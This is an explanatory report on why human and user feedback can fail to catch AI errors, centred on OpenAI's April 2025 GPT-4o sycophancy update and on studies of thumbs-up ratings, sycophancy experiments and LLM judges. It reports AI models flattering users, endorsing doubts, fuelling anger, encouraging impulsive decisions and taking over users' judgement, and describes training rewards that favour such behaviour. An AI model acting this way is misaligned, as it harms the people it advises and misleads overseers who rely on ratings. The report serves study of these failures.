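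Expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They often sensed that something was wrong but didn't act on it. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21%) than after seeing a correct assessment (17%).

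Results are more encouraging when a task breaks down into definite requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked court documents against a list of legal requirements with an AI's help. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its help corrected more of their own errors than it introduced. A long argument about a passage has no such list, but a reviewer could still search the text for each quotation. In the reading experiments, this would have exposed the invented evidence but not the model's selective use of real quotations.

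## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The evaluators in the reading and programming tasks approved wrong answers because they could not spot the mistakes. People may also approve an answer because it takes their side. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The update's main fault was sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users had liked it in tests, and the main warning before release came from employees who had spent time talking to it.

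### The evidence before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the signals the company had when it decided to launch the update.

| Signal | What it covers | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed prompts, testing maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
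| Expert testers | Long hands-on sessions with the model | Some said it felt slightly off |

An A/B test gives a small share of users the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI's account includes no figures for this test and doesn't separate its three measures. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) fills in some of this detail, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate updates on users, who preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Picking the most popular of several candidates works like best-of-n sampling with users as the reward model, so this step may have favoured flattery even before anyone weighed the results.

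None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but then "slightly off" understates what the testers had noticed.

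OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in a blog post about OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. How much weight testers deserve depends on how often they also object to good updates. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. An objection then raises the chance that the update is bad from 10% to 31%. That would justify delaying the update to test for whatever the testers had noticed, but not abandoning it.

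### How a reward for popularity can encourage flattery

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

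A simple formula shows how this could happen without any change to the primary signal itself:

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

Here w is the weight on thumbs votes. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan, and a frank answer scores 0.4 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.6 lower on the thumbs signal. The frank answer leads by 0.20 when w is 0.2, but the flattering answer leads by 0.10 when w is 0.5, and training then makes flattery more common.

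The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together, and testing each one separately would not reveal this. For example, if the frank answer leads the flattering one by 0.20 and three further changes each cut that lead by 0.08, the frank answer stays ahead after any two changes but falls behind after all three.

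The new reward also made the A/B test less informative, because the test counted the same kind of vote that training had just rewarded.

### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI states that it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and released the update despite doubts from some testers. It is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that the changes may together have made the model more sycophantic, with user feedback "likely" amplifying the shift. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory feature worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

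A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams had traced the problem to the excessive weight given to exchanges users liked. The explanation is plausible and the accounts are consistent. The most direct test would be to train the same update without the thumbs reward and compare the two models, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention such an experiment.

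### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users had complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". But people who complain in public, like people who press a thumbs-up button, aren't a random sample of users, so the complaints don't show that most users disliked the update. The A/B test may have correctly measured what users preferred on average. A stronger objection to the update is that flattery can harm people who want advice, even when they enjoy being flattered.

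The version OpenAI restored had a similar fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the restored version, which OpenAI kept to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing the two versions could show only whether the update flattered people more than a model that already flattered them too much. OpenAI needed a separate standard to judge whether either version was acceptable.

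### Promises and later reports

OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and publish the known limitations of each update. It planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

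In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not explain how. OpenAI still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people return to a useful product, though the HH test suggests they may also return to a flattering one.

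OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a sycophancy score that it used as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Some improvement was to be expected, since OpenAI had trained the model to do well on this kind of score. Early A/B tests are more informative because they used real traffic. In a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Random sampling also avoids relying on the users who choose to vote.

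OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* later introduced a set of test prompts about a related risk, emotional reliance on the chatbot. By May 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company was using simulated users to test how extended conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance develop. During online experiments, it also checked for undesirable answers on these subjects and no longer looked only at whether users liked the model.

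These checks can still conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of a new model's messages complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for its predecessor, so the violation rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so 9.9% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. But online experiments can easily miss rare failures. A problem that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of 100,000.

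It is harder to judge from outside whether OpenAI has kept its promise about blocking launches. The clearest evidence would be an update that users liked but OpenAI held back because testers objected. Commercial pressure works against such decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

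### What a thumbs-up measures

Only some users vote, and an update can change which ones. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with the old version, and 1% of satisfied users vote, compared with 3% of dissatisfied users. About 57% of the votes will be thumbs-up (0.8 / 1.4). Now suppose an update satisfies the same people but pleases them more, so 2% of them vote. The thumbs-up share rises to 73% (1.6 / 2.2), although no more users are satisfied than before. Randomly assigning users to versions would not prevent this, because the version itself affects who votes.

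In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem with votes on Anthropic's chatbot Claude. As models improve, fewer people have basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the votes. A change in the thumbs-up rate may therefore reflect a change in what people vote on.

Users also usually vote before acting on the answer. They can tell immediately whether a reply sounds supportive, but may need days to learn whether the advice was good.

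Interconnects, a blog about AI, suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as users do when they vote on replies. A crowdworker judging a reply to a stranger's business plan has less reason to enjoy the praise. But the crowdworker also knows less about what the stranger needs, so replacing users with outside judges would remove useful information along with the bias.

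### Ratings of flattering and harmful answers

Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers on more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over a personal decision, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the average interaction.

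This doesn't show that people liked these conversations because of the risk. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may be grateful for any help, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. The pattern did hold across subjects, so the mix of topics probably doesn't explain it.

A reward model trained on more than raw votes may behave differently. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, which were meant to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing this way had little effect on the share of answers that did so, whereas user votes seem to reward the behaviour.

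In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sycophancy with two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an AI reply that either supported that person or agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows how the results differed between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI.

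| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

An A/B test that recorded only the measures in the first two rows would have favoured the sycophantic model. Each participant saw only one kind of AI and so gave absolute ratings rather than comparisons, but the preference for flattery still appeared. It also appeared when people judged replies to an imagined dispute, so it may not depend on users rating answers about their own lives.

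But the second experiment had no neutral comparison. Cheng and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking a model that accused them. The critical version may also have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been with no advice, and nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts. The first experiment is better evidence of harm, because its critical reply matched the judgement of outsiders.

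### Feedback after the consequences

One remedy is to ask people to rate a response later. *RLHS* (2025) describes a training method that simulates what happens after someone follows a model's recommendation and collects the rating with that hindsight. Ordinary RLHF produced higher immediate satisfaction, but training on hindsight ratings produced higher ratings after the outcome, more real benefit to the user and less regret. A developer choosing between the two models by immediate ratings would pick the wrong one. However, the method depends on how accurately the consequences are simulated, which is easier to do for a purchase than for advice about a marriage.

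The Claude votes include some natural cases of hindsight. Some users returned to a conversation after sending a message Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". Interactions with signs that users had acted against their own values received far fewer thumbs-up votes than average. But interactions in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs still received more than average, and most of those users said they still believed them rather than expressing regret.

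Delaying ratings therefore helps only when people find out that the advice was bad. Someone whose message is rejected can easily tell, but someone who believes a conspiracy theory may never see it tested in a way they accept. Users' standards can also drift over months, as they did in Chatbot Arena, so a developer should follow users of both versions over the same period. The developer should include people who stop using the product, since they may have the most to regret.

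### Complaints that LLM judges undervalue

User feedback can still contain information that other signals miss, particularly when users explain what went wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this by having models revise faulty answers with and without a user's complaint.

They began with answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a language model plant four kinds of error in each, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition. This produced 2,000 faulty answers, each with a simulated complaint explaining what was wrong. They also took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after filtering out positive feedback and complaints about personal taste. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised the answers. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem.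 In a separate test, it chose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

The last column below is the win rate of the revision made with feedback.

| Problem and reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Win rate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini | 86.3% | 95.6% | 45% |
| Planted errors, Qwen | 49.2% | 80.8% | 58% |
| Real complaints, Gemini | 70% | 89% | 39% |
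| Real complaints, Qwen | 26% | 53% | 42% |

Feedback raised the rate of fixes in all four settings, but in three of them the judge preferred the revisions made without feedback. (For Qwen on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9%, a similar gain.) A developer who relied on this judge would probably reject an update that taught the model to fix what users complain about.

Some of those preferences may be reasonable, because both revisions might fix the error and the one made without feedback might be better written. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not. For planted errors, the judge chose the fixed answer in 80.8% of Qwen's cases but only 54.6% of Gemini's. For real complaints, it did so in 54% of Qwen's cases and 34% of Gemini's.

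They argue that models struggle to recognise corrections they could not have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors it had been able to correct unaided, and 72.2% for errors it had corrected only with feedback. This fits their explanation, but the second group of errors may be harder for any judge to see. Revisions made without feedback also included a larger share of style changes, which the judge seemed to favour.

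The complaints in this study contain much more information than a thumbs-down. When the researchers told the models only that an answer was wrong, the fix rate rose by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen, compared with 9 and 32 when the complaint included an explanation of the correction. This is consistent with OpenAI's view that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The study provides no evidence about rewarding a model for thumbs-up votes, which is where flattery would be rewarded most.

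The results for planted errors are also much more trustworthy than those for real complaints. Human annotators agreed well with the automatic check on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The researchers did not check the judge's choices between revisions against human choices, and a small trial confirmed that people find such long, specialised answers very hard to compare. Every simulated complaint was correct by design, but a real user may be mistaken. The check measured whether the revision addressed the complaint, so a model that gave in to a user's error could be credited with a fix. The judge would then be right to prefer the other answer.
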